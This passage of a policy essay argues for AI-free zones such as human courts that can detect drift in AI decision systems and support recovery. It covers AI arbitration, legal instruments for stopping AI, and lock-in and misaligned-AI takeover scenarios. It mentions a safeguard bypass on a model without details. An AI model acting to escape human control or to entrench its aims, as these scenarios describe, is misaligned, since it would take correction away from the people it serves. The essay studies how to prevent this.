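A zone can also fail without anyone abolishing it, because people take their business elsewhere. Suppose a human court has fixed costs of $10 million a year for its buildings, registers and permanent staff, and each case costs another $500. With 20,000 cases a year, the average cost per case is $1,000. If half of those cases go to a faster AI service instead, the average rises to $1,500, and if only 4,000 cases remain, it rises to $3,000. If the court has to cover its costs from fees, each departure raises the fees for the remaining users, which gives them more reason to leave.

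People with simple disputes will probably leave first, so the court is left with the slow and expensive cases and looks even less efficient. It also publishes fewer rulings, so lawyers have less recent law to rely on and the court becomes less useful to everyone else.

American civil trials declined in a similar way long before chatbots. The US Constitution still guarantees a jury in most federal lawsuits over money. But Marc Galanter found in *The Vanishing Trial* (2004) that the share of federal civil cases ending in a trial, with or without a jury, fell from 11.5 percent in 1962 to 1.8 percent in 2002. People instead settled, went to private arbitrators, or had a judge end the case before trial.

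### Arbitration by AI

Arbitration is private judging, in which two parties agree to accept an arbitrator's decision. AI has begun to draw some of these disputes away from human arbitrators. The American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) announced the November launch of a service for two-party construction disputes that needed no witnesses. The service initially took claims of up to $25,000, according to the National Law Review, and it has since opened to commercial disputes.

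The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page describes the procedure, which both parties must agree to use. The AI summarises their claims and evidence, and they can correct the summaries. It then analyses the main issues and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews, edits and issues. The parties never see the AI's analysis or draft, so they cannot tell how much the arbitrator changed. This is level 1, and it has the weakness that Green found in other rules requiring human oversight.

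The association (AAA) advertises that its AI arbitrator cuts costs by 35 to 45 percent and time by 20 to 25 percent. In February it estimated a larger time saving, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026). Cases would take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, a cut of 40 to 50 percent. Little evidence supports either estimate. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the service had issued no awards by March, partly because both sides had to consent. The AAA now cites "early results" for its savings but doesn't say how many cases they cover.

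Users have therefore been slow to leave human arbitrators. Simson (2026) reported in March, in *Excitement, Tinged With Skepticism, Over AAA's AI Arbitrator*, that lawyers were excited about the tool but reluctant to be the first to try it. That reluctance may not last. The American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026) describes a survey in which arbitration professionals who regularly used AI trusted it significantly more than those who did not. Using AI may have made them trust it, or people who already trusted it may have been more willing to use it.

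The requirement for mutual consent is also weaker than it looks, because parties can consent in advance. The AAA expects to move eventually into consumer and employment disputes, according to Bloomberg Government. A company could then put AI arbitration into its standard contracts for new employees and customers, few of whom would read the clause.

One party to a dispute can submit its own account to the AAA's Resolution Simulator and get a simulated decision without the other side's consent (American Arbitration Association, 2026). If both sides did this and settled on the figure it predicted, AI would in effect have decided the dispute before any arbitrator saw it. Arbitration statistics would show only that the two parties had settled.

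Public courts may come under similar pressure. In September 2026, the AI company Clio hired the AAA's president to run its judiciary business, according to Law360's *AAA President Joining Clio To Lead Courts Expansion*.

### California's attempt to keep arbitrators human

Under California's SB 574, arbitrators may not delegate any part of their decision-making to generative AI from January 1, 2027 (Carolino, 2026, *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys' generative AI use*). They must also tell the parties before relying on AI-generated information from outside the record. The bill passed the state's two legislative chambers by 40 to 0 and 75 to 0 (Farella Braun + Martel, 2026, *SB 574 Advances*). Rules that keep AI out can evidently be popular while few people make money from breaking them.

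The law's effect on the AAA's service is less clear. In *California Senate Bill 574 proposes AI regulations for attorneys, arbitrators* (2026), the law firm Reed Smith read an earlier version of the bill as keeping the service out of California-based arbitration altogether. The AAA can answer that a human already decides every case. A judge would then have to rule on whether someone who edits an AI's draft has delegated part of the decision.

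The law might not survive a challenge either. Federal law requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements, and the Supreme Court has struck down state policies that interfere with arbitration's basic features. David Horton, a law professor quoted by Bloomberg Government, thinks a categorical state ban on AI in arbitration could fail for that reason.

Breaches would also be hard to prove. Arbitration is confidential, and American courts generally cannot examine an arbitrator's reasoning. Horton doubts that even an invented citation would be enough to overturn an award. When a man accused an arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide his dispute with the games company Valve, a federal court dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction without ruling on the question. A Canadian decision did set aside an award because the arbitrator had relied too much on AI. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces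 Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone would detect such reliance in an award with no obvious mistakes.

### Communities and countries that held back a technology

The Amish, a Christian group in North America, are the best-known example of people who adopt technology selectively. Each local congregation decides what its members may use, judging a device mainly by its effect on the community. Many congregations ban telephones in the house but allow a shared one in a shed. The rules last because members know one another, worship together and can exclude anyone who keeps breaking them. The Amish population has grown quickly despite these restrictions.

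But the Amish don't have to defend themselves or run a state. The United States provides their army, their courts and most of their hospitals, and it has granted them exemptions, including a 1972 Supreme Court ruling that let their children leave school after the eighth grade. They also sell furniture and food to people who use modern machines. An AI-free court could learn from how the Amish make decisions, particularly their habit of considering each tool separately. But it could not copy their position, because the rest of the country depends on its courts in a way it doesn't depend on the Amish.

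Cash is a closer parallel because it is a fallback the public has nearly stopped using. Since July 1, 2026, Swedish grocery shops and pharmacies with a staffed till have had to accept cash up to a fixed amount (Yttergren, 2026, *Ny kontantlag i matbutiker 1 juli 2026*). Banks must also take cash deposits, and the central bank advises households to keep at least 1,000 kronor (about €90) per adult at home, according to PCh24.pl's *Gotówka to nie wybór* (2026). Norway strengthened its rule in October 2024 and lets consumers pay up to 20,000 kroner in cash at most staffed shops.

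The Swedish law won much of its support from fear of war and of power or network failures, and from concern for people who cannot manage without cash. A politician can easily explain what happens if cards stop working for a week. The gradual loss of human influence is harder to explain because there is no single event to describe. An AI-free zone might therefore attract more support as protection against outages and cyberattacks, even if its designers care more about preserving human influence.

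The Swedish law also shows how a fallback can stay weak. It requires shops to accept cash but doesn't make anyone carry it, and SRF's *Läden in Schweden müssen wieder Bargeld annehmen* argues that this isn't a real comeback for cash. One grocery shop was refusing cash just before the law took effect, according to Dagens PS's *Trots ny lag* (2026). A shop can also avoid the requirement by removing its last staffed till, so the law gives shops a slight incentive to replace cashiers with machines. A rule that required human review only in offices that still employed reviewers would have the same flaw.

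In June 2023, about 94 percent of voters in the Swiss canton of Geneva approved a constitutional right to "digital integrity", which includes a right to an offline life. Only another popular vote can remove it. The right helps people who want to deal with the authorities on paper or at a counter, but it does not keep the office independent of AI, because a clerk may still type their answers into an AI system. The right has also never been tested by serious competition, since Geneva loses little business by keeping a few counters open.

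Japan's supposed retreat from firearms would be the most encouraging precedent, because guns decide wars. Noel Perrin told the story in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese armies were using them on a huge scale. After the Tokugawa family united the country in the early 1600s, its government licensed the gunsmiths and restricted their output. The warrior class went back to swords for over two hundred years. Perrin attributes this partly to their contempt for a weapon that let a farmer kill a swordsman.

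Historians have since challenged much of this. David Howell, among others, has shown that villagers went on owning large numbers of guns, mostly to keep boar and deer off their crops. Lords also kept guns in their arsenals. Japan kept its guns but stopped fighting with them and improving them. It could do this because one family had defeated its rivals and the sea kept foreign armies away. When American warships arrived in 1853, the Japanese rushed to buy and build modern weapons, and the old government fell within fifteen years.

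Japan's experience supports Dafoe's argument more than it refutes it, because Japan's restraint lasted while it faced no competition. In *No True Scotland*, the blogger criticalmaas collects other cases of premodern societies not adopting a useful technology. He thinks they should make people somewhat more open to the idea that technology could have developed differently, but he also considers whether they tell us much about the modern world. Ideas and weapons now travel far faster, and no large country is as isolated as Japan was.

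### Which laws are hardest to undo

A zone with strong competitors needs legal protection that outlasts the government that created it. The main instruments differ in who can repeal them.

| Instrument | Example | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Professional rule | The AAA's guidance on AI for arbitrators | The body that issued it |
| Ordinary statute | California's SB 574, Sweden's cash law | A majority of legislators |
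| EU regulation | Article 22 of the GDPR | EU institutions, with the support of most member states |
| Constitutional provision | Geneva's right to an offline life | Voters in a referendum, or a large majority of legislators elsewhere |
| Treaty | The ban on anti-personnel mines | Any member, for itself, by giving notice |

Professional rules are quick to write and can be very precise, because the people who draft them know the work. They are also the easiest to drop. If clients began to prefer arbitrators who used AI, a professional body's own members would press it to relax its rules.

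The firms in the game need a rule that binds even those who never agreed to it, and a statute can do this. *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists a new law that stops employers from relying only on AI to discipline or dismiss someone. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that if an employer relies mainly on AI, a person has to corroborate the result. No employer in the state can now gain an advantage over the others by dropping the human reviewer, but the law requires no more than level 1.

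Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects. It allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and cases that a law authorises. In 2023 the EU's highest court narrowed the loophole that the word "solely" seemed to leave, ruling that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Anyone affected can bring a case, so enforcement doesn't depend on a government that may have lost interest. But in November 2025, seven years after Article 22 took effect, the European Commission proposed loosening it as part of a plan to reduce the burden of digital rules on business.

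Constitutional provisions are the hardest laws to repeal within a country. Broad principles can cover technology that nobody foresaw, as Germany's did with voting machines, but judges decide what they mean and might come to read a right to "a human decision" as requiring only a human signature. A safer provision would require that people be able to do the work without AI, and leave the details of testing to ordinary law.

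Even a well-worded right is of little use without funding. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that institutions will come to treat human judgment as a costly bottleneck, and that each crisis will divert funds from slow, preventive work. Sahoo proposes constitutionally protected budgets that only a supermajority could change. In his simulation, ordinary safeguards delayed an irreversible loss of human capacity from 15–20 years to 25–35 but did not prevent it. Sahoo chose the equations that produced these numbers, so they are not a forecast. The proposal is still sensible, because a government that cannot abolish a court can often cut its funding until it can no longer do its job.

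Treaties are the only instrument in the table that deals with competition between states, but a government can usually leave one. In 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states moved to withdraw from the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines because they feared Russia. They had accepted the ban when it put them at little disadvantage. A treaty on AI-free zones would probably last longer for vote counting and criminal trials, where states would gain little by leaving, than for AI evaluation.

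The closest current proposal is the Manchester Compact. On November 30, 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will promote the compact during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

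As announced, the compact is a set of principles, and G20 agreements are not normally binding. "Human control" could also mean as little as level 1. But the provisions on disclosure and independent checks could matter more than the general promise, because they would help countries notice sooner when another has left. To protect AI-free zones, governments could add a short list of decisions, such as convicting someone of a serious crime, that each government will keep people able to make without AI. They could then let foreign observers attend the drills, as many countries already do for elections.

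### Who pays for a slower service

A slower human service harms some people much more than others. A large company can wait a year for a judgment, but a builder owed $20,000 may go bankrupt first, and someone with no other income may be unable to pay the rent while an official reads their file. If an arbitrator working without AI charges $5,000 and one using AI charges 40 percent less, a ban on AI makes the builder pay $2,000 more. Supporters of AI-free zones tend to have secure jobs and few urgent claims, so they should be careful about asking poorer people to wait.

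Letting everyone choose between a human service and an AI one does not solve this. If the human service is expensive, only rich people will use it, and everyone else will get the AI. If it is free but slow, people who are able to wait will choose it. In both cases the human service will handle different cases from the AI, which makes it less useful as a check on AI.

Governments can move most of the cost away from users. They could pay for the human service out of general taxation, or charge a small fee on automated decisions. A fee of $20 on each of a million automated decisions would raise $20 million, enough for 10,000 human decisions at $2,000 each. People who left for the AI service would then help fund the human one. But the fee would also make the zone's budget grow as AI spread, so its staff might become reluctant to object to that spread.

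A zone that handles only a random sample can compensate the people it delays. The court that decided 740 of its 20,000 disability appeals without AI could pay those claimants a provisional benefit while they waited. If they waited two months longer than the others and received $1,000 a month, this would cost about $1.5 million, or $74 for each appeal the court hears. Some of that money would go to claimants who win and were owed it anyway. The court should not demand the rest back from those who lose, since they did not choose the slower procedure. Courts pay jurors, usually a small amount, on similar grounds.

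Some delays are too dangerous to make up for with compensation. An asylum seeker facing deportation tomorrow, or a parent trying to recover an abducted child, needs a decision today. The zone should have a human duty judge for such cases. If none is available, it should let AI help and should record the exception. If keeping AI out made a child wait, the rule would lose public support as soon as a newspaper reported the case.

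## Using a zone to recover, and what that is worth

Keeping a zone staffed, funded and legally protected only preserves the chance to use it. To take back a function they have lost to AI, people need five things to happen in order:

1. The zone survives.
2. Someone in it notices the failure.
3. A body with the authority to act does so.
4. The zone has enough people and records to take the function back.
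5. Institutions rebuild a normal service.

If any of these doesn't happen, the recovery fails.

### A power cut that people ended by hand

On December 23, 2015, attackers broke into the computers of Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. At one company, Kyivoblenergo, they disconnected 30 substations for three hours, according to SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016). The operators could no longer rely on their control systems, so they switched to manual mode, and crews went to substations to restore power by hand.

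Most of the recovery from the Ukraine cyberattack was straightforward. The substations and people who could run them were still there. Customers noticed the failure immediately, the companies needed nobody's permission to operate their own equipment, and everyone agreed on the goal. Getting back to normal was slow. Hunton's *NERC Report Highlights Lessons Learned from Ukraine Electric Utility Cyber Attack*, a law firm's summary, says operators had to work under constraints for a long time after power returned.

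The attack partly inspired an American law, the Securing Energy Infrastructure Act. *Risch, King Bill Protecting Energy Grid from Cyberattacks Becomes Law* (Office of Senator Jim Risch, 2019) reports that the sponsors thought the damage could have been worse if Ukraine's grid had not relied on older, less networked technology. They wanted the United States to consider a "retro" approach, with analog and manual controls for the most important parts of its own grid (Route Fifty's *Plan to Dumb-Down the Power Grid In Name of Cybersecurity Passes Senate*, 2018). An attacker would then need physical access to the equipment.

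Legislators passed the law four years later, and it provided only for research. It set up a two-year pilot programme at the national laboratories and a working group, and required a report to Congress. Even after an example of a fallback working, they did not require any power company to keep manual controls, or people who could use them.

### Losing access to AI and losing trust in it

In June 2026, users of a leading AI model lost access to it in one evening. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9. On June 12, the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department issued the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US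 Order* (2026).

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company understood that officials had learned of a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic objected that the weakness was narrow and that other public models could do the same things. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of how the law can halt AI systems, reports that Anthropic then trained a filter to block the method and that Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1.

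Users had lost access to Fable 5, but they had no new reason to doubt its earlier answers. They knew exactly when it had stopped working and could switch to Anthropic's other models or a rival's. The model had been public for only three days, so few offices could have come to depend on it.

Losing trust in AI is a different problem. The system still answers on time, but people have reason to think its answers are wrong or serve someone else's interests. They have to decide whether to switch off a system that appears to work, then work out which of its past decisions to reverse. Switching to another company's model may not help, because both models may make the same mistakes.

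Gradual disempowerment would mostly involve this second problem, developing slowly. A slow drift is harder to recover from than an outage, partly because it has no obvious starting point. In Ukraine, the companies noticed the power cut at once but had missed the intruders for about six months before that. Attackers who only wanted to alter a few readings might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

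Suppose AI makes a court slightly harsher on disability appeals each year, so that the share it grants falls by half a percentage point annually. Nobody would notice the change from year to year. Comparison with a court that decided 740 appeals a year without AI could reliably reveal a gap of about five points, which would take ten years to develop. By then, a profession that had stopped recruiting could have lost about two thirds of its members, whereas in an outage the staff would still be as skilled as they were the day before.

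Drift also damages what people need to repair it. The old settings are still correct after a power cut, but after ten years of drift the case files, the precedents and perhaps the law itself contain the system's errors, and someone has to decide how far back to go to find reliable records. People may not agree that anything has failed, since some will have benefited from the change and younger people will never have known anything else.

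### What each step needs and how it can fail

Suppose an AI system decides a country's disability claims and has wrongly refused more people each year for a decade. A court that works without AI hears a sample of the cases and has the legal power to suspend the system.

For the zone to survive, the court needs money, a building, staff and files that it can use even if the rest of the government no longer works as it should. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the general point that a fallback has to remain usable under the conditions that caused the failure. The court would fail this test if the company that supplies the claims system also ran the court's payroll and stored its files. The judges could check by listing everything the court needs from outside in an ordinary month and marking whatever arrives only through AI. Gradual budget cuts could also end the zone.

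The judges have to notice that their decisions differ from the AI system's and recognise the difference as a fault in the system. The ministry might reply that claimants are healthier than they used to be, or that the judges are too lenient. The court therefore needs its own evidence, such as medical examinations by doctors who have not seen the AI's assessment.

Existing law gives little help with this. Perez finds that in almost every legal instrument on AI, the evidence for stopping a system comes from the company it regulates. Under the European Union's AI Act, for example, an organisation must suspend a high-risk system if it has reason to think the system is dangerous even when used as instructed. But the provider writes the instructions, and the Act gives the organisation no independent way to discover the danger. A zone could supply independent evidence if the law required somebody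 to consider it.

**A body with authority acts.** Perez used a public database of reported incidents to examine how often anything stops a harmful AI system. Two AI models from rival companies separately classified 1,400 incidents, and Perez settled their disagreements. Removing cases in which AI was incidental left 1,213. In 972 of them, or 80 percent, nothing stopped the system while the harm was happening.

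In 340 of those 972 incidents, somebody could have stopped the system but did not. In the other 632, nobody had the means, usually because they lacked legal or institutional authority (506 incidents) and less often because they lacked the technology (126). In incidents involving physical harm or AI agents acting largely on their own, the technology was usually what was missing. Institutions were responsible for 209 of the 241 stops. Companies withdrew products, agencies and courts issued orders, and providers cut off services. The other 32 stops came from a cutoff built into the system.

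The database collects things that went wrong, and a system stopped in time often leaves nothing to report, so the 80 percent figure is not the chance that an attempt to stop AI will fail. The finding about authority also depends on Perez's choice to count deepfakes and similar content as problems of missing law. The two AI models could make the same errors, too. When Perez rechecked 24 incidents on which they agreed, chosen because they were difficult or important, five needed correcting.

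Perez also surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI. Only seven contained a binding requirement to stop a system or make it possible to stop, and only three of those covered systems already in operation. None of the forty specifies who may let a stopped system restart, or on what evidence. The American government stopped Fable 5, but it used export-control powers, which would not work against a domestic benefits system. The government's letter also gave no details of the danger, so outsiders could not judge whether the order was justified.

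People with the authority to stop a system may still not use it. American courts heard challenges to COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, but let judges keep using it in bail and sentencing despite documented errors and racial bias. In February 2026, riders at a station near Boston walked past a man trapped in an escalator for more than 20 minutes without pressing the stop button beside them. He later died. A disability court is likely to hesitate even longer, because its evidence will be statistical and suspending the system will hurt people immediately.

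The law can make hesitation harder by naming the person who has to decide and setting a deadline. Perez similarly proposes that if organisations that use AI produce credible evidence of danger, a regulator should have to evaluate it and give a reasoned decision within a fixed period. Perez would also require emergency orders to include reasons, expire soon unless renewed, and set conditions for restarting the system.

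Stopping a system may also require several companies to act together, since one may run the model, another the program that uses it, and a third the servers. Voluntary cooperation is a weak basis for this. When companies and internet bodies worked together against the Conficker computer worm, which appeared in 2008, one participant said the coalition "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

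Perez proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities should have a duty to keep essential services going when AI is interrupted, though not necessarily at their normal level. Rules for each sector would set a minimum, such as enough capacity to triage patients, authorise payments or keep water running. The regulator would need a similar plan so that it could act without the systems it might have to stop. Institutions would also keep offline copies of essential records and practise restoring them.

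Perez finds that neither AI law nor the American continuity rules for health data, electricity and banking require organisations to be able to deliver their services without AI. The continuity rules only require them to plan for emergencies and recover afterwards. The proposed duty to maintain a service without AI is the best legal basis yet for a fallback zone, but it is designed for a temporary interruption. A minimum service that people could bear for two weeks might be cruel if it lasted two years.

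After a drift, people also have to correct past decisions. If the AI refused 20,000 disability claims a year for ten years, officials would have 200,000 files to review. At 400 files a year each, 50 trained officials would need ten years and could do no current work in that time. The government could begin with the groups whose claims the court had most often found wrongly refused. But if the AI had kept only its own summaries and discarded the doctors' letters, the officials would have to examine claimants again, and some would have died by then.

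**Institutions rebuild a normal service.** The country could train enough people to decide every claim, or it could build a new AI system that people had independent grounds to trust. Either would take years, and the greatest danger during that time is that the backlog grows and ministers turn the old system back on. A new system could also have the same fault if its developers trained it on the old one's decisions. The court's decisions would be especially valuable because developers could test the new system against thousands of cases that AI had not influenced.

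The return of Fable 5 is a useful model for this stage. Anthropic fixed a specific fault, the government checked the fix, and access came back in steps. A disability system could similarly restart with the simplest claims, and handle harder ones only after its decisions matched human decisions on a sample of claims. Recovery doesn't have to restore the old arrangement. If people can again decide how claims are judged, they may reasonably choose to let AI handle most of them.

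### When recovery stops being possible

Institutions have always changed partly because the people running them died, quarrelled or changed their minds. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that AI able to do any job as well and as cheaply as a person could remove this source of change. An institution that pursued the same aims for millions of years would then be technically feasible.

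Their argument has three parts. Computers can store a detailed description of an institution's aims, or a whole AI mind that holds them, and correct copying errors almost perfectly. The institution could then run on AI staff who shared its aims. If some staff drifted from those aims, it could start a fresh copy of the original mind and ask it to settle difficult questions. Finally, an institution that already dominated the economy and the military could afford enough surveillance to prevent anyone from building a rival.

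The paper claims that this would be feasible but does not predict that anyone will do it. It also assumes that somebody first learns how to make AI reliably hold the intended aims. If nobody learns this and AI keeps advancing, then according to the paper, misaligned AI would probably end up in charge, which would be no easier to reverse.

This puts a time limit on an AI-free zone. A court with its own staff and evidence, and the power to suspend AI systems, is the kind of rival such an institution would want to close. The zone therefore cannot wait indefinitely for the public to become concerned, and finding a fault in the zone's fifth year is worth more than finding the same fault in its thirtieth.

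Forethought also describes a more hopeful possibility, in which an institution resists all changes except those that particular people decide to make. To keep the option of reversing automation, a country could build its automated agencies so that a human assembly had to renew their powers every ten years, and so that they shut down safely if it refused. This would work only if the assembly had independent judgment, which an AI-free zone is supposed to preserve. The same techniques could help protect democracy from later rulers, so stability is dangerous mainly when the aims are bad or nobody can revise them.

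### Which failures a zone could help with

Some researchers have proposed disaster refuges, which are well-stocked shelters whose occupants would rebuild civilisation after a catastrophe. In *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, Beckstead (2015) reasons that such a refuge would help only if a catastrophe occurs, people in the refuge survive it, and they can help civilisation recover when people outside could not. Beckstead then considers which proposed catastrophes meet the last two conditions.

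A refuge would make the difference to recovery in few catastrophes. Some catastrophes would kill the people in the refuge as well, and Beckstead counts runaway AI among these. Others, such as earthquakes, would leave so many people and resources elsewhere that the refuge wouldn't matter. The world also already has unintended refuges, including submarines, government bunkers and more than a hundred largely uncontacted peoples. Beckstead doubts that purpose-built refuges would be crucial in most cases and suspects that other measures, such as conventional work on biosecurity and nuclear security, would do more good.

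An AI-free zone could help a society recover when it has come to depend on AI that it no longer trusts, but people still control enough of the police, the budget or the legislature to act. A courthouse with paper files would change nothing if a hostile AI controlled the army, and most offices would manage without a zone if one company's model disappeared for three weeks, as Fable 5 did.

When estimating a zone's value, designers should also subtract what would survive without it. Retired judges, small offices that never bought the software and countries that adopted AI late would preserve some ability to work without AI. Beckstead argues that a refuge would add little to the world's total stock of food and skills, but might be valuable because it would keep a coordinated group together with what they needed. The same is true of zones. A country might have 2,000 retired judges and only 50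 in its AI-free court, but the 50 would have current files, a building and the legal power to start work immediately.

Beckstead's doubts about refuges do not apply directly to AI-free zones. His paper leaves out slow cultural and political changes, partly because a shelter would be of limited use against them. People in a shelter mostly wait for a disaster, whereas people in a zone work throughout the gradual disempowerment and might detect it early enough to matter.

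### A rough estimate

Beckstead gives no numerical estimate, but the five steps let us try one for a zone. The chances in this table are invented. Each assumes that everything before it has gone well, so we can multiply them.

| Step | Chance of success | Chance of full recovery if this step were certain |
|---|---|---|
| The zone survives | 0.7 | 9.0% |
| Someone notices | 0.5 | 12.6% |
| A body with authority acts | 0.6 | 10.5% |
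| People and records are enough | 0.5 | 12.6% |
| Institutions rebuild normal service | 0.6 | 10.5% |

The chance of getting through all five steps is 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.063, or 6.3 percent. The zone would therefore fail about fifteen times in sixteen, even though no single step looks hopeless. If the chance of a failure serious enough to need the zone is 10 percent, the zone is worth up to 0.1 × 0.063, or 0.63 percent, of what a recovery would save. For a country that valued those savings at $1 trillion, that would be at most $6.3 billion over the period the 10 percent covers.

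The figure is a maximum because society might recover without a zone. If the chance of that were 2 percent, the zone would add only 4.3 percentage points, and its value would fall to 0.43 percent. The estimate is also sensitive to small errors. Raising all five chances by 0.1 gives a 14 percent chance of recovery, and lowering them all by 0.1 gives 2.4 percent, a sixfold difference. The estimate therefore cannot settle whether a zone is worth a particular sum, and is more useful for deciding which part of the zone to improve.

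On these numbers, making it certain either that the failure is noticed or that there are enough people and records would double the chance of recovery, from 6.3 to 12.6 percent. Guaranteeing the zone's survival, which is the main effect of constitutional protection, would raise it only to 9 percent.

Noticing the failure deserves priority because the later chances depend on how early it is noticed, which the multiplication does not show. Suppose the zone is no more likely to notice the failure but does so ten years earlier, when more officials are still trained and companies have less power to resist. If the chance that a body acts then rises from 0.6 to 0.8, and the chance that people and records are enough rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the chance of recovery becomes 11.8 percent. This would nearly double the value of the zone without any change to its fallback.

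Recovery is unlikely if any one of its steps is unlikely to succeed. If nobody had the legal power to suspend the AI, and this lowered the chance of action from 0.6 to 0.1, recovery would have a 1 percent chance even if the staff performed well in their drills. A planner should look for such a step before spending money on improving the others.

### What a zone is worth if nothing goes wrong

In this example, there is a 90 percent chance that the failure never happens. A zone that was useful only in a catastrophe would probably lose its funding long before one occurred, so the benefits it provides in ordinary times matter a great deal.

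The court that decides 740 of its 20,000 disability appeals without AI illustrates the cost. If AI normally lets each judge decide 400 appeals a year instead of 200, deciding those 740 without it takes about two extra judges. At $300,000 each, including staff, they cost $600,000 a year. Provisional benefits for the claimants who have to wait add $1.5 million, which brings the zone's total cost to about $2.1 million a year.

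Suppose a software update causes the AI to wrongly refuse 5 percent of claimants, or 1,000 people a year. At $1,000 a month, each would lose $12,000 over a year, for a total of $12 million. If the AI-free appeals exposed one such error every five years, a year sooner than anyone else would have, they would protect an average of $2.4 million a year for people who were owed it. The court could justify the zone on those grounds without mentioning the loss of human influence.

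Other benefits are harder to measure. Trained staff could keep urgent work going if a supplier withdrew its model or an attacker disabled it. Developers would have reliable human decisions to test their systems against. Claimants might accept an AI's decision more readily if they knew people regularly checked similar decisions.

These benefits come mainly from zones that do some work every day, because a reserve team that waits for a disaster finds no errors in ordinary years.

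### Other uses of the same effort

By this estimate, a preventive measure that lowered the chance of failure from 10 percent to about 9.4 percent would be worth as much as the zone's maximum of 0.63 percent. Several proposals are intended to lower it much further, though nobody has shown that they would.

One proposal is to give everyone an AI delegate that advises them and pursues their interests. This is one of the main recommendations of *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)*, a forum post whose title refers to the fear that people will lose power once their labour has no value. A delegate could invest its owner's savings as skilfully as a bank does, and warn its owner if voters were about to lose control of their government. The post argues that most of the problem would be solved if every person had a delegate early enough.

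Replies to the post raise serious objections. Weak delegates would not protect ordinary people against the legal departments of companies and governments, and strong ones might become available only after most people had lost their bargaining power. Somebody would also have to pay for the delegates and run them. A government that did so could require the delegates to obey its laws above all, and then it could rewrite those laws. One commenter asks what happens if each citizen has a single older model and the state has tens of thousands of newer ones. Another answers that powerful groups disagree with one another and would compete over any such system, so none could easily take it over.

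Delegates could do far more than a zone if they worked as intended, because they would help people every day and in every institution. But people might still need a zone to check that the delegates were loyal.

Another approach is to have many different AI systems, so that no single company's choices affect everyone. The forum post proposes requiring AI companies to let outside firms retrain their models to serve users better. The Intelligence Curse, a series of essays about the same fear, calls for AI that small businesses can adapt to their own knowledge, and tools that make workers more productive instead of replacing them. Both would help keep institutions dependent on people.

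Variety would reduce the power of any one developer but is a poor substitute for a human check, because a hundred firms that retrain the same underlying model may keep many of its mistakes. The Intelligence Curse also predicted that people would remain useful partners for AI for at least a few years, based on early measurements of how slowly AI was learning to handle long tasks. AI has since improved much faster than those measurements implied, so there may be less time for such tools to help.

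Limits on autonomy would keep AI as a tool. *Engineering the future*, from Keep The Future Human, proposes allowing systems that are highly capable, general or autonomous, but not all three at once. People would make the important decisions, and developers would have to give evidence of how rarely a system could exceed its limits. According to the essay, society would keep almost all the benefits of AI and could build more powerful systems later if somebody found a safe way.

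These limits would make a sudden takeover less likely and would keep more people in work. They would do less against gradual disempowerment, because people can still come to rely on a tool that only gives advice.

Slower development would give every other measure more time. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies called for an international ability to control the pace of AI development. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed agreed checkpoints and placing outside evaluators within the companies. Perez points out that slowing the development of new systems does not settle who may stop one that is already running. The Intelligence Curse opposes a pause because enforcing it would require a very powerful authority, which might use its control of AI against the public.

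These measures and a zone affect each other's value. If slower development halved the chance of failure to 5 percent and changed nothing else, the zone's maximum value would also halve, to about 0.3 percent. But slower development would give people longer to notice a drift and train replacements. If the extra time raised the chances of noticing and of having enough people and records from 0.5 to 0.7 each, the chance of recovery would be 12.3 percent, and the zone would be worth up to 0.62 percent, almost as much as before.
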